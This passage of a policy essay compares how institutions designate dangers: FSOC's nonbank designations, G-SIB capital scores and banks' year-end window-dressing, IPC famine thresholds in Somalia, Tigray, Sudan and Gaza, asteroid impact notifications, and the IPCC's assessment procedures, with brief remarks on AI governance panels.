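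The standard for designation was also changing. Donald Trump ordered a review of the process in April 2017, and that November the Treasury recommended weighing the costs of designation and the likelihood of a firm's distress. By October 2018 Trump's appointees held most of the council's votes. The change of administration therefore probably mattered a lot for Prudential, somewhat for AIG and not at all for GE Capital.

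### One law and four readings of it

Congress has never defined a "threat to the financial stability of the United States", so the council defines the phrase in its guidance. The Federal Register (2026) contains the latest proposal and the council's account of what the proposal would change.

| Guidance | Harm that counts as a threat | Likelihood of distress | Benefits must justify costs | Other remedies first |
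|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | "Significant damage" to the economy | In the text, but not applied to MetLife | No | No |
| 2019 | "Severe damage" to the economy | Assessed | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Not assessed | No | No |
| 2026 (proposed) | "Severe damage" to the economy | Assessed | Yes | Yes |

Successive revisions of the guidance came under presidents of different parties. An unchanged company might have met the criterion in 2018, failed it in 2020 and met it again in 2024.

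Under the 2019 guidance, the council would first look for risky activities across the whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider a single company only if that failed. Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, argued in April 2023 that a designation under that guidance could take six years. In November 2023, her council dropped the requirement to address activities first, along with the cost-benefit test and the assessment of likelihood.

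On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose bringing all of them back. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), another law firm, concludes that the proposal would generally restore the structure and substance of the 2019 guidance. In addition, the council would count obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome financial regulation, as possible risks to stability. According to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, it would also offer an "off-ramp": before any designation, it would tell a company or its regulators how to reduce a risk and give them time to do so.

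The proposal treats likelihood more carefully than the 2019 guidance did. Because failures are so unpredictable, the council would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would instead use the assessment to judge how much good a designation might do, which avoids some of the false precision in the example above.

Some of the council members who voted for the proposal dislike designation altogether. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that Paul Atkins, chairman of the securities regulator, called the power "ill-advised and flawed from the start". Jonathan Gould, who heads the regulator of national banks, said at the meeting that he had worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private attorney. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, had asked the Treasury in 2025 to repeal the previous guidance. An observer could reasonably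 doubt that this council would designate a powerful company even on good evidence, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The council had not announced a final version of the proposal by early December 2026. Comments closed on 14 May. Treasury staff briefed the members on the comments on 15 July, and the council then said it would keep working towards a final text, but it took no recorded action on the guidance on 29 September. The 2023 guidance therefore still appears to be in force, though the current members do not want to use it.

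Congress may make the change harder to reverse. On 9 February 2026 the House passed a bill that would require the council to work with a company and its main regulator before designating it (Rep. Bill Foster, *Rep. Foster’s Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House*, 2026). Foster, a Democrat and the bill's sponsor, argues that the long designation process can delay a more immediate response. The bill has been with a Senate committee since 11 February (LegiScan, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025*, 2025).

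### Eight years without a designation

The council designated no companies under Biden either, although its 2023 guidance made designation easier. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the agencies on the council, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, even though its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation, and that two other committees met regularly to watch for risks.

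The inspectors accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee need meet only when a company is under in-depth review. That would correct the paperwork, but the committee would lose a regular occasion to ask whether the council should be reviewing a company. If it met only after a company had been selected, it could not notice that the selection process had stopped working.

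It is hard to tell whether the council missed anything. The worst shock in those years came in March 2020, when investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds, which many companies use like bank accounts. The Federal Reserve had to lend to support the funds. The danger came from how the whole class of funds worked, so designating one company would hardly have helped. This supports the preference for addressing risky activities before designating individual companies.

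FSOC had already tried that approach on the same funds, however. In November 2012 it proposed to recommend reforms to the securities regulator, which adopted its own in 2014, but the funds still needed help in 2020. An activities-based approach depends on regulators who may do less than the council thinks necessary. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, three advocacy groups oppose the 2026 proposal because it would make dangerous companies harder to designate. Their objection has merit if the existing regulators are slow or lack the necessary powers.

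### A decision over one weekend

American regulators can act much faster under a different law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Customers with more than the insured $250,000 may then lose money. Under the systemic risk exception, the FDIC can protect them if the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend this, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the president.

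On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank disclosed a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the morning of 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day. The decision took two days, compared with 520 days for the council's designation of MetLife.

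Several things made this possible. The run was visible to everyone, so regulators had little to prove, and they had to act before business opened on Monday. Nobody with much to lose was in a position to object. The depositors gained, the bank's owners had already lost control, and other banks paid later through a special levy, which the FDIC first estimated at about $16 billion. The law provides for scrutiny afterwards, including a review by Congress's audit office, but no hearing beforehand.

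The authorities acted quickly but very late, when the exception could only limit the damage from the bank's failure, not prevent it. Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. A bank automatically faces the strictest rules at $250 billion, a threshold Congress had raised in 2018. The authorities decided in a weekend that the failure of a bank below this threshold could endanger the whole financial system.

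Nobody can show whether the regulators were right, as with an outbreak that doctors contain early. The fear of a wider panic had some basis, since regional banks stayed under pressure for weeks and the rescue of Credit Suisse in Switzerland followed a week later. But large depositors now have more reason to expect protection next time, so they have less reason to check whether their bank is safe.

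### Warnings that call for an answer

The European Systemic Risk Board can send warnings and recommendations to the EU, its member states and their financial authorities, but it does not designate companies and cannot issue binding orders. Recipients must follow a recommendation or explain why they have not. The board grades their replies and can tell the Council of the EU if it finds one inadequate.

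Like FSOC, it consists mainly of officials, but the chair and two vice-chairs of its scientific committee also vote. The central bank governors on the board often help run the authorities that receive its warnings. This overlap gives the board good information and makes its recommendations practical, but members may be reluctant to criticise a colleague who could later criticise their own country.

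In September 2016 the board warned eight countries that house prices and household debt were making them vulnerable: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It published the warnings 67 days later, a delay that matters little for a danger that builds up over years.

In 2019 the board went further and sent recommendations to six of the eight countries because it thought they had not done enough. Austria received one in a further round, published in February 2022. Only the United Kingdom, which had left the EU by then, never got one. Some governments had reasons for refusing. The Netherlands continued to allow mortgages worth 100% of a home's value, arguing that a lower limit would shut out first-time buyers. That is a political choice about who should bear a risk, and the board had at least made the government defend it.

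Reported compliance with recommendations is better. The board graded most countries fully or largely compliant with some of its early ones, including a 2011 recommendation that every member state give an authority the task of protecting the financial system as a whole. However, the board is judging compliance with its own recommendations, and a country can satisfy many of them by passing a law or writing a report. Countries that don't comply can also take years to do so. The 2011 recommendation asked for legislation by mid-2013, but Italy did not create its committee for this task until a decree of December 2023.

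American law contains a similar duty. If FSOC formally recommends stricter rules for an activity, the regulator concerned must adopt them or explain in writing within 90 days why not. The 2026 proposal would add a less formal version, in which FSOC notifies an agency of a risk and asks for a written reply by a set date. Unlike a designation, such a notice would not give companies a decision to challenge in court.

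On 22 September 2022 the European board issued its first general warning about the whole EU financial system. It saw severe risks from the worsening economy, falling asset prices and the effects of both on banks, and urged authorities to preserve or strengthen the reserves that absorb losses. It published the warning a week later, after the Bank of England had already stepped in to buy government bonds. The Bank was trying to stop forced sales by funds, many of them based in Ireland and Luxembourg, that served British pension schemes.

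No crisis on the scale of 2008 followed the September 2022 warning in the EU, but that alone doesn't make it a false alarm. The warning's influence is hard to establish. France decided in December 2022 to raise the extra capital that banks must hold against a downturn from 0.5% to 1% of their risk-weighted assets, but Germany had ordered a similar increase in January, eight months before the warning.

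## Triggers set by a number: bank scores, famine thresholds and asteroid odds

FSOC took 520 days to designate MetLife and then lost in court, partly because the judge found that it had departed from its own guidance. Setting a numerical threshold in advance seems to avoid these problems, because officials only have to compare a measurement with the threshold, and outsiders can check whether they did. Financial regulators use one such threshold for the world's largest banks, food security analysts use several for famines, and astronomers use one for asteroids.

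### How a bank gets its score

Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, publishes a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world economy. These banks must hold extra capital. The list is based on scores from a formula written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards.

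The formula, in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, gives equal weight to five categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness with other financial firms, complexity, and substitutability, which means how hard it would be for other banks to take over services such as payments. The categories contain 13 indicators in all. For each indicator, the score is the bank's share of a world total in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

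*indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000*

The sample, which represents the world's banking sector, consists of the 75 largest banks, the previous year's global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and any others that national supervisors add. A bank's score in each category is the average of its indicator scores, which are weighted equally except in the substitutability category. Its overall score is the average of its five category scores, rounded to a whole number. A bank that scores at least 130 goes on the G-SIB list.

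The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the world totals for the end of 2024, so we can score an invented bank. To keep the example short, we assume the bank's substitutability score is 80.

| Category | Indicator | Invented bank (€ billion) | World total (€ billion) | Indicator score | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 1,400 | 112,282 | 124.7 | 124.7 |
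| Cross-border activity | Claims | 500 | 26,525 | 188.5 | 186.1 |
| | Liabilities | 400 | 21,778 | 183.7 | |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms | 150 | 11,305 | 132.7 | 122.5 |
| | Debts to financial firms | 140 | 11,117 | 125.9 | |
| | Securities outstanding | 220 | 20,204 | 108.9 | |
| Substitutability | Four indicators | – | – | – | 80.0 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 14,000 | 715,872 | 195.6 | 149.9 |
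| | Assets that are hard to value | 9 | 756 | 119.0 | |
| | Securities held for trading or sale | 60 | 4,445 | 135.0 | |

The category scores add up to 663.2. Dividing by five gives 132.6, which rounds to 133, so the bank narrowly makes the list. It must hold extra common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €500 billion, it needs €5 billion more equity than it would if it were not on the list.

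### The 2026 list

The surcharge rises in steps, which regulators call buckets. The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, describes how the 29 banks on the list are distributed.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
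| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The same 29 banks were on the 2025 list. The only changes were that BNP Paribas moved up a bucket, to a 2% surcharge, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one, to 1%, as Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*. Three banks had changed bucket a year earlier (FSB, 2025).

The regulators assess the whole industry every year, but the process is slow. The 2026 list uses figures from the end of 2025, which were almost 11 months old when the list came out, and a higher surcharge normally takes effect more than a year after that. The regulators publish the world totals, the thresholds and each bank's indicators, so a bank can check how its result was calculated.

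Supervisors can use their judgement to override the formula, either by adding a bank that scores below 130 or by moving one between buckets, though the Basel Committee expects them to do so only rarely. To guard against bias, supervisors must give a stronger justification for the outcome they have most reason to favour. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case for a lower surcharge than for a higher one, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors.

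The committee also used judgement in designing the formula. In 2013 it found that banks dominant in payments, custody and underwriting were scoring higher than it had intended, so it capped the substitutability score at 500. The change may have been sensible, but the committee made it after seeing the results. Publishing the formula makes such changes visible but cannot prevent them.

### How banks trim their figures

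Most of the indicators are measured on the last day of the financial year, so a bank can lower its score by cutting its positions briefly around that date. Suppose the invented bank cuts its over-the-counter derivatives, contracts made directly between two parties, from €14,000 billion to €10,500 billion just before 31 December. Its complexity score falls to 133.6 and its overall score to 129. The bank drops off the list and needs €5 billion less capital, even if it restores the contracts in January.

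Regulators call this window-dressing. It is difficult to prove, because banks do less business at the end of December anyway and other rules also use year-end figures. To address this, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared banks close to a bucket threshold, which can gain a lot from a small reduction in their scores, with banks in the middle of a bucket, which gain nothing from one. They compared the groups before and after the surcharges began in 2016, using quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks that accounted for 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives.

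Before 2016 the groups behaved similarly. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold reduced their derivatives significantly more at year-end. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the total year-end fall, or some €30 trillion (about 5% of global activity), to the G-SIB rules. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), puts the effect at 3% to 5%. They found a similar pattern in short-term lending against securities, but the evidence was weaker.

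Some banks seem to have escaped designation this way. Naylor and colleagues cite a study that recalculated EU banks' scores using figures from neighbouring quarters. Between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than those figures implied, and three avoided the list altogether. Because scores are shares of a total, a bank that trims its figures also harms banks that don't, by raising their scores.

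Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, do not accept that the evidence is robust. Their members would have to pay for any stricter reporting, and the difference between banks near a threshold and those far from it is hard to explain in any other way. But the researchers used confidential data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

The most direct remedy is to stop scoring banks on a single day's figures. In March 2024 the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the whole year, preferably of daily values, starting in 2027. The committee had not settled the matter by June 2026. Payments, underwriting and trading volume don't need averaging because banks already report them as totals for the year. The US Federal Reserve has proposed averages for some indicators in its own rules.

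Smaller steps would also help. The invented bank saves €5 billion by cutting its score by four points because doing so takes it across a threshold. If the surcharge instead rose smoothly, by half a percentage point for every 100 points, the same cut would save about €0.1 billion, which might not be worth the effort.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was on every list from the first, in 2011, until it failed in March 2023. The list published four months before its failure placed it in the lowest bucket. Customers had already begun to leave, and they withdrew about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. On 15 March the Swiss central bank and financial regulator said that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. On 19 March the government announced that UBS would take it over, backed by emergency loans and a state guarantee.

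The formula worked as the Basel Committee intended. It measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and ignores how likely the failure is. By that standard, the designation was correct, and the Swiss authorities' quick intervention suggests that they agreed. Leaving out likelihood also lets the committee avoid the argument about it that FSOC lost in court.

But the list was no use as a warning. A bank's score may even fall as a crisis approaches, because a bank that is losing customers shrinks, and smaller banks score lower. The extra capital also did not save Credit Suisse, whose immediate problem was that depositors no longer trusted it. Even an accurate score can be misunderstood. People who hear that a bank is "systemically important" could easily assume that somebody is watching it for signs of trouble, which is a separate job.

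The score also cannot detect a danger that grows across all the banks at once. It measures each bank's share of the sample total, so it would not change if every bank in the sample doubled its holdings of risky assets.

### The three famine thresholds

Measuring a famine is harder than adding up a bank's accounts. The usual standard is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC (unrelated to the climate panel, the IPCC). Analysts developed it in Somalia in 2004, and a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and regional bodies now runs it. It has five phases, from minimal food insecurity to famine. An area is in famine if it meets three conditions:

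- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five suffer from acute malnutrition;
- at least two in every 10,000 people die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The threshold for deaths is very high. In a city of 500,000 people, it means 100 deaths a day, which would kill about 7% of the population in a year.

In most countries a working group, usually chaired by a government official, does the regular analysis and tries to reach consensus. If the evidence points to famine, or if the group cannot agree, the evidence goes to the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent specialists in food, nutrition and mortality. The committee was set up because a finding of famine attracts enormous attention and a mistaken one would damage the system's credibility. When evidence for one of the conditions is missing,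 the committee can infer that the condition is met from the other conditions and the circumstances, and classify a famine "with reasonable evidence".

The classification obliges nobody to send food. Like a PHEIC, it is a mobilising declaration, and government ministers or UN officials often announce it.

### Somalia: a threshold that waits for deaths

The UN declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011 and extended it to more areas in the following weeks. Analysts had been warning of a disaster for months, but donors gave much more after the declaration than before it. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, over half of them among children under five. Roughly half of the deaths occurred before the declaration.

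Much of this delay follows from the definition. People sell their animals, then eat less, then fall ill, and deaths come last. Because the designation requires a certain death rate, experts cannot make it until deaths reach that rate, however quickly they work. The IPC also publishes projections, and its fourth phase, "emergency", is meant to prompt action well before famine. But donors and journalists watch for a declaration of famine, so in practice the last threshold has become the most important.

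In September 2022, during Somalia's next great drought, the review committee projected a famine in the districts of Baidoa and Burhakaba before the end of the year. Aid increased, and the committee never confirmed that the thresholds had been crossed. The projection was probably a success, since the famine it described did not occur. But even without a confirmed famine, researchers estimated that the drought caused some 43,000 additional deaths in Somalia in 2022, about a sixth as many as the famine of 2011.

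Because the thresholds are rates for a particular area, they can also mislead about how many people are dying. A camp of 20,000 where two people per 10,000 die each day is in famine, with four deaths a day. A region of two million with a rate of 1.5 is not, although 300 people die there each day. Allocating aid by designation alone would wrongly put the camp first.

### Tigray: no data, no famine

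War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. An IPC analysis in June 2021 found 353,000 people in Tigray and neighbouring areas in the most extreme category of hunger, more than anywhere since Somalia in 2011. The Ethiopian government did not endorse the analysis. Mark Lowcock, then the UN's humanitarian chief, said publicly, "There is famine now."

The IPC never classified a famine in Tigray. It had counted households in catastrophic conditions, but a famine classification also depends on malnutrition and deaths, and the review committee did not have enough data on those to decide. It could only warn of a risk of famine in the months ahead. After that, a blockade kept most aid and most survey teams out of Tigray, and the government allowed no further IPC analysis there. Estimates of civilian deaths in the war run to hundreds of thousands, and nobody knows how many of those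 people starved.

Anyone who wants to prevent a famine designation has an incentive to block access to the starving region, because doing so also blocks the evidence that would lead to one. The numerical standard made this worse, because officials could correctly say that famine had not been established under it. A committee with only a verbal criterion, such as "mass death from hunger", might have felt able to make a decision based on reports from doctors and refugees.

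### Sudan: a government withdraws

Sudan's civil war began in April 2023. In February 2024 MSF reported that a child was dying every two hours in Zamzam, a large camp for displaced people in North Darfur. Nearly a quarter of the young children it had examined were acutely malnourished, which was below the 30% threshold for famine. Fighting and restrictions on aid made further surveys difficult, and the review committee did not confirm a famine in Zamzam until 1 August 2024, almost six months after MSF's report.

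The Sudanese government denied that there was a famine. On 23 December 2024 it suspended its participation in the IPC system, accusing it of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. The IPC published its next findings the following day, identifying famine in two more camps near the city of El Fasher and in part of the Nuba Mountains. In November 2025 it also identified famine in El Fasher itself and in Kadugli, a besieged city in the south.

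The episode reflects well on the review committee, which can work without a government's endorsement, so Sudan's withdrawal did not stop the classification. Similarly, when South Sudan's government refused in 2020 to accept a finding that famine was likely in Pibor county, the IPC released the finding anyway. A government can still do more to prevent a designation by controlling roads and permits than by voting against it.

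### Gaza: the argument moves to the measurements

On 22 August 2025, the IPC classified a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It estimated that more than half a million people across the Gaza Strip faced catastrophic hunger. Israel, which controlled the entry of food and most outside observers, rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering its standards to reach it.

The accusation concerned the malnutrition threshold. The 30% figure applies when survey teams weigh and measure children. Where they can't, the IPC accepts upper-arm measurements, which are much quicker to take. The threshold is then 15%, and conditions must also be deteriorating rapidly. In Gaza City, the share of children malnourished by this measure had risen from 4.4% in May to 16.5% in July. The IPC had adopted the alternative years before, so it did not change the rule for Gaza. But few people outside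 the field had heard of it, and a standard known to the public as "30%" will look manipulated when experts apply 15%.

Critics had a better argument about deaths. In a governorate of nearly a million people, the threshold implies close to 200 deaths a day, but Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the whole war. The review committee replied that most such deaths go unrecorded, because people die at home or of infections that hunger has made fatal, and because the health system had largely collapsed. It inferred from the other evidence that deaths had passed the threshold. The inference is reasonable, but it is an expert judgement, and people who expected a measurement were bound to dispute it.

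The committee's earlier record on Gaza makes bias towards alarm less likely. In March 2024 it warned that famine was imminent in the north. In June it reviewed the evidence again and concluded that famine was not occurring, because more food had arrived. It also declined to endorse another organisation's analysis that found famine possible in April. After a ceasefire in October 2025 and larger food deliveries, the IPC reported in December that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

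### The alert that FEWS NET withdrew

The committee had disagreed with the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds. The United States created it in 1985 after the famine in Ethiopia. FEWS NET uses the IPC's scale but does its own analysis, so it can publish without the consent of the affected country's government.

On 23 December 2024 FEWS NET warned that famine was unfolding in the northernmost part of Gaza. Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, who as Treasury Secretary had defended FSOC's designation of MetLife, publicly called the alert irresponsible. He objected that FEWS NET had assumed a population of 65,000 to 75,000, when most of those people had left and perhaps 15,000 or fewer remained. American officials asked for a retraction, and within days FEWS NET withdrew the alert for revision.

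Lew had a point about the figures. Every famine threshold is a share of the population, so an error in the population figure affects all of them. With 70,000 people, the threshold for deaths is 14 a day, and with 15,000 it is three. The same amount of food also provides more per person when there are fewer people. FEWS NET would have had to correct its estimate in any case.

The problem was how the correction was made. A body that disagrees with its analysts can publish its objections and let them respond. Instead, a senior official of the country that paid for the analysis attacked it, and the analysis was taken down. Outsiders could not tell how much of the decision was due to the population figures and how much to the pressure. Fixed thresholds did not protect FEWS NET from this, or from going offline altogether a month later, when the new US administration froze foreign aid. It resumed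 publication later in 2025.

### Famine warnings in late 2026

On 27 November 2026 two UN agencies warned that hunger would worsen significantly in 16 places over the next six months. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) names Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen as facing the most serious threats. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) lists southern Africa and the dry regions of Central America among the new entries. An earlier edition, which WFP announced, listed 13 places and still counted Palestine among those of highest concern.

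The latest case in Somalia shows how the IPC can warn of famine before people die. In September, the IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) described a new risk from flooding caused by El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that alters rainfall around the world. In a plausible worst case, displaced families around Baidoa would face famine. In a November update, also titled *SOMALIA* (2026), the IPC concluded that the risk was receding. Williams (2026) reported in *Baidoa famine risk eases* that the extreme floods had not come and were unlikely before the end of the year, though the area remained in the emergency phase and 5.3 million Somalis faced crisis levels of hunger or worse.

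The worst case was plausible at the time of the September warning, so the warning was not a false alarm, but readers who overlooked the word "risk" could easily mistake it for one.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies formed on a UN recommendation, issues a notification when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Because the criterion is the probability of impact, a notification can be correct even if the asteroid misses.

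A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Event | Chance of impact (NASA) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Discovery | Not yet known |
| 27 January 2025 | The chance passes the threshold | Just over 1% |
| 29 January | The network issues its notification | Just over 1% |
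| 18 February | Peak | 3.1% |
| 20 February | New observations | About 0.3% |
| 24 February | Astronomers rule out a significant danger | About 0.004% |

The network issued its notification two days after the asteroid met the criterion, as quickly as WHO's fastest decision. It was the network's first such notification. The asteroid's impact probability peaked at 3.1%, the highest astronomers had recorded for an object of that size.

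The odds tripled and then collapsed, which is how the calculation normally behaves, though many people found it strange. Astronomers can only work out a range of possible positions for an asteroid eight years ahead. For simplicity, this range can be pictured as a line in space. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide. If the line is 1.3 million kilometres long, Earth lies on it and every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. Further observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 430,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. As the line shrinks further, the chance either keeps rising or, if Earth is no longer on the line, drops to almost zero.

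A rise from 1% to 3% is therefore much weaker evidence of disaster than it seems. If 300 asteroids each have a 1% chance of impact, and the estimates are sound, about three will hit. Those three must pass 3% on the way to certainty, but only about three in every 100 asteroids that reach 3% go on to hit Earth. So about 100 of the 300 will reach 3%, and about 97 of those will miss. 2024 YR4 also passed 3% before further observations ruled out an impact.

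A trigger at 1% has a very low positive predictive value, since about 99 of every 100 asteroids that only just cross it will miss. It is still a good rule because a false alarm does little harm. A notification mainly gets astronomers to point more telescopes at the object, which is the quickest way to find out whether the danger is real. The expensive steps have stricter conditions. Governments are advised to begin preparing on the ground when an object larger than about 20 metres has a 10% chance of impact within 20 years. 2024 YR4 never came close to that threshold.

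The rule cannot help with an asteroid that nobody has detected. In 2013, one about 20 metres across exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach to Earth.

### Why the asteroid rule works better

| | Banks | Famine | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | Damage if the bank failed | Harm already under way | Chance of future harm |
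| Who controls the evidence | The banks | Often a government or armed group | Observatories that share it publicly |
| How someone can distort it | By trimming figures at year-end | By keeping survey teams out | Hardly at all |
| Time to designation | Almost 11 months after the date of the figures | Often months after the first reports of mass deaths | Two days after the odds passed 1% |

Astronomers have several advantages in applying a numerical threshold. An asteroid does not respond to the threshold, as a bank near 130 points does. Several centres in the United States and Europe calculate the odds separately from the same public observations, so no single institution could suppress an inconvenient result. In January 2025 nobody stood to lose much from a notification about 2032, and the 1% rule would probably have worked less smoothly if a company had.

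The number did save time in that case, because astronomers had already agreed how much risk justified a notice. A number saves less time when the data are slow to collect. In Zamzam, the review committee could apply its thresholds within weeks of receiving adequate evidence, but the evidence took months to arrive.

Fixed thresholds also limit some kinds of pressure. A minister cannot easily persuade the Basel Committee that a score of 180 is really 120, and Sudan's government could not argue that 30% was too low a bar for its own people. The pressure shifts to the inputs, such as the date on which banks count their derivatives, the number of people left in northern Gaza, or the permits for survey teams. Few outsiders follow these technical matters, so pressure there may attract less notice than an open attempt to influence a committee's vote. Anyone who sets a threshold should expect this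 and decide who will check the data. The same applies to a computing threshold for AI models, which relies on figures that the developer holds.

Missing evidence affects the three systems differently. An asteroid's impact probability already accounts for what astronomers don't know, so they can calculate it from a few nights of observations. A famine threshold requires a measured rate, and when nobody can measure it, famine usually isn't designated. Tigray suggests that this default is dangerous. It would be safer to let experts designate a famine based on a stated probability that the thresholds have been crossed, and to treat a refusal of access as a reason to raise that probability. The IPC's "reasonable evidence" category partly allows this, but it still requires good data on most of the conditions.

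However, a probability is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. Astronomers calculate orbits with laws that have worked for centuries, and new observations soon show whether they were right. No comparable theory predicts when a government will let food convoys through or when depositors will lose confidence in a bank. Whether such a danger passed a threshold of "1%" would depend mostly on the opinion of whoever did the estimating. The threshold might still be useful, but the experts would have to defend their estimate as a judgement.

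## Scientific assessments on a fixed schedule: the IPCC and the ozone panels

Climate scientists have had more practice than most at defending a shared judgement about an uncertain danger. Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. The IPCC makes no designations. It has no list of dangerous emitters and no threshold that triggers a response. Authors may describe the effects of a given amount of warming but may not tell governments how much to accept.

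Even so, advocates of an international AI panel cite the IPCC more often than any other body, and the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI both partly resemble it. It appeals to them because researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the IPCC has produced an account of a disputed science that nearly every government has accepted. Governments also give up little by taking part, since they help to approve the summary and can then ignore it. They would find it much harder to agree on a panel that could designate a country's leading AI company as dangerous.

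### Who can change what

The members of the IPCC are governments. Scientists write the reports, mostly as unpaid volunteers, and an elected bureau of scientists manages the work.

Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the bureau chooses the team and may add people known for their publications. Each team should reflect a range of scientific views and normally include at least two authors from developing countries.

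The authors assess existing research, and they must point out competing views that have significant scientific support. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with the comments. After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

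Governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers and then meet to approve it line by line. They do not approve the chapters, which run to thousands of pages, in this way.

| Text | What governments do | Limit on their power |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, schedule and budget | Decide them | None |
| Chapters | Comment on drafts, then accept each report as a whole | The authors are responsible for the content |
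| Summary for policymakers | Approve every line | It must be consistent with the chapters |
| Longer text of the final synthesis report | Adopt it section by section | It must be consistent with the earlier reports |

Governments can therefore delete or soften a finding in the summary, but they can't insert one that the chapters contradict. The authors attend the session and can object.

Chapters must also agree with the summary, and once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may make substantive changes only for this purpose. This led to a dispute after a session in Madrid in 1995, where governments approved the statement that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, revised it afterwards, and the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting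 peer review. Santer had followed the procedure, but outsiders had little way of knowing that. Authors must now list such changes in writing for the governments.

### Six or seven years for an assessment

A full IPCC assessment typically takes six to seven years, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC meeting in Sofia fails to agree timeline for seventh assessment report*. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* reports that the sixth took nearly eight, from October 2015 to July 2023. That assessment produced three main reports, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, followed by a synthesis.

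Special reports are faster. On 12 December 2015 the Paris climate conference asked the IPCC for a report on warming of 1.5°C. The IPCC agreed in April 2016, and its member governments approved an outline that October, ten months after the request. The IPCC published the report on 8 October 2018. The process took 1,031 days, about twice as long as the final stage of FSOC's review of MetLife.

Even a special report can take years to start. Governments chose cities as the topic of one in 2016 but did not agree on an outline until mid-2024, and the IPCC plans to publish the report in March 2027.

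This pace suits climate science fairly well because most of its findings are still useful seven years later, while few findings about the abilities of AI models would be. In January 2024 governments considered replacing the large assessment with a series of shorter reports on specific topics, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, but they kept the usual format.

### A three-year argument about ten months

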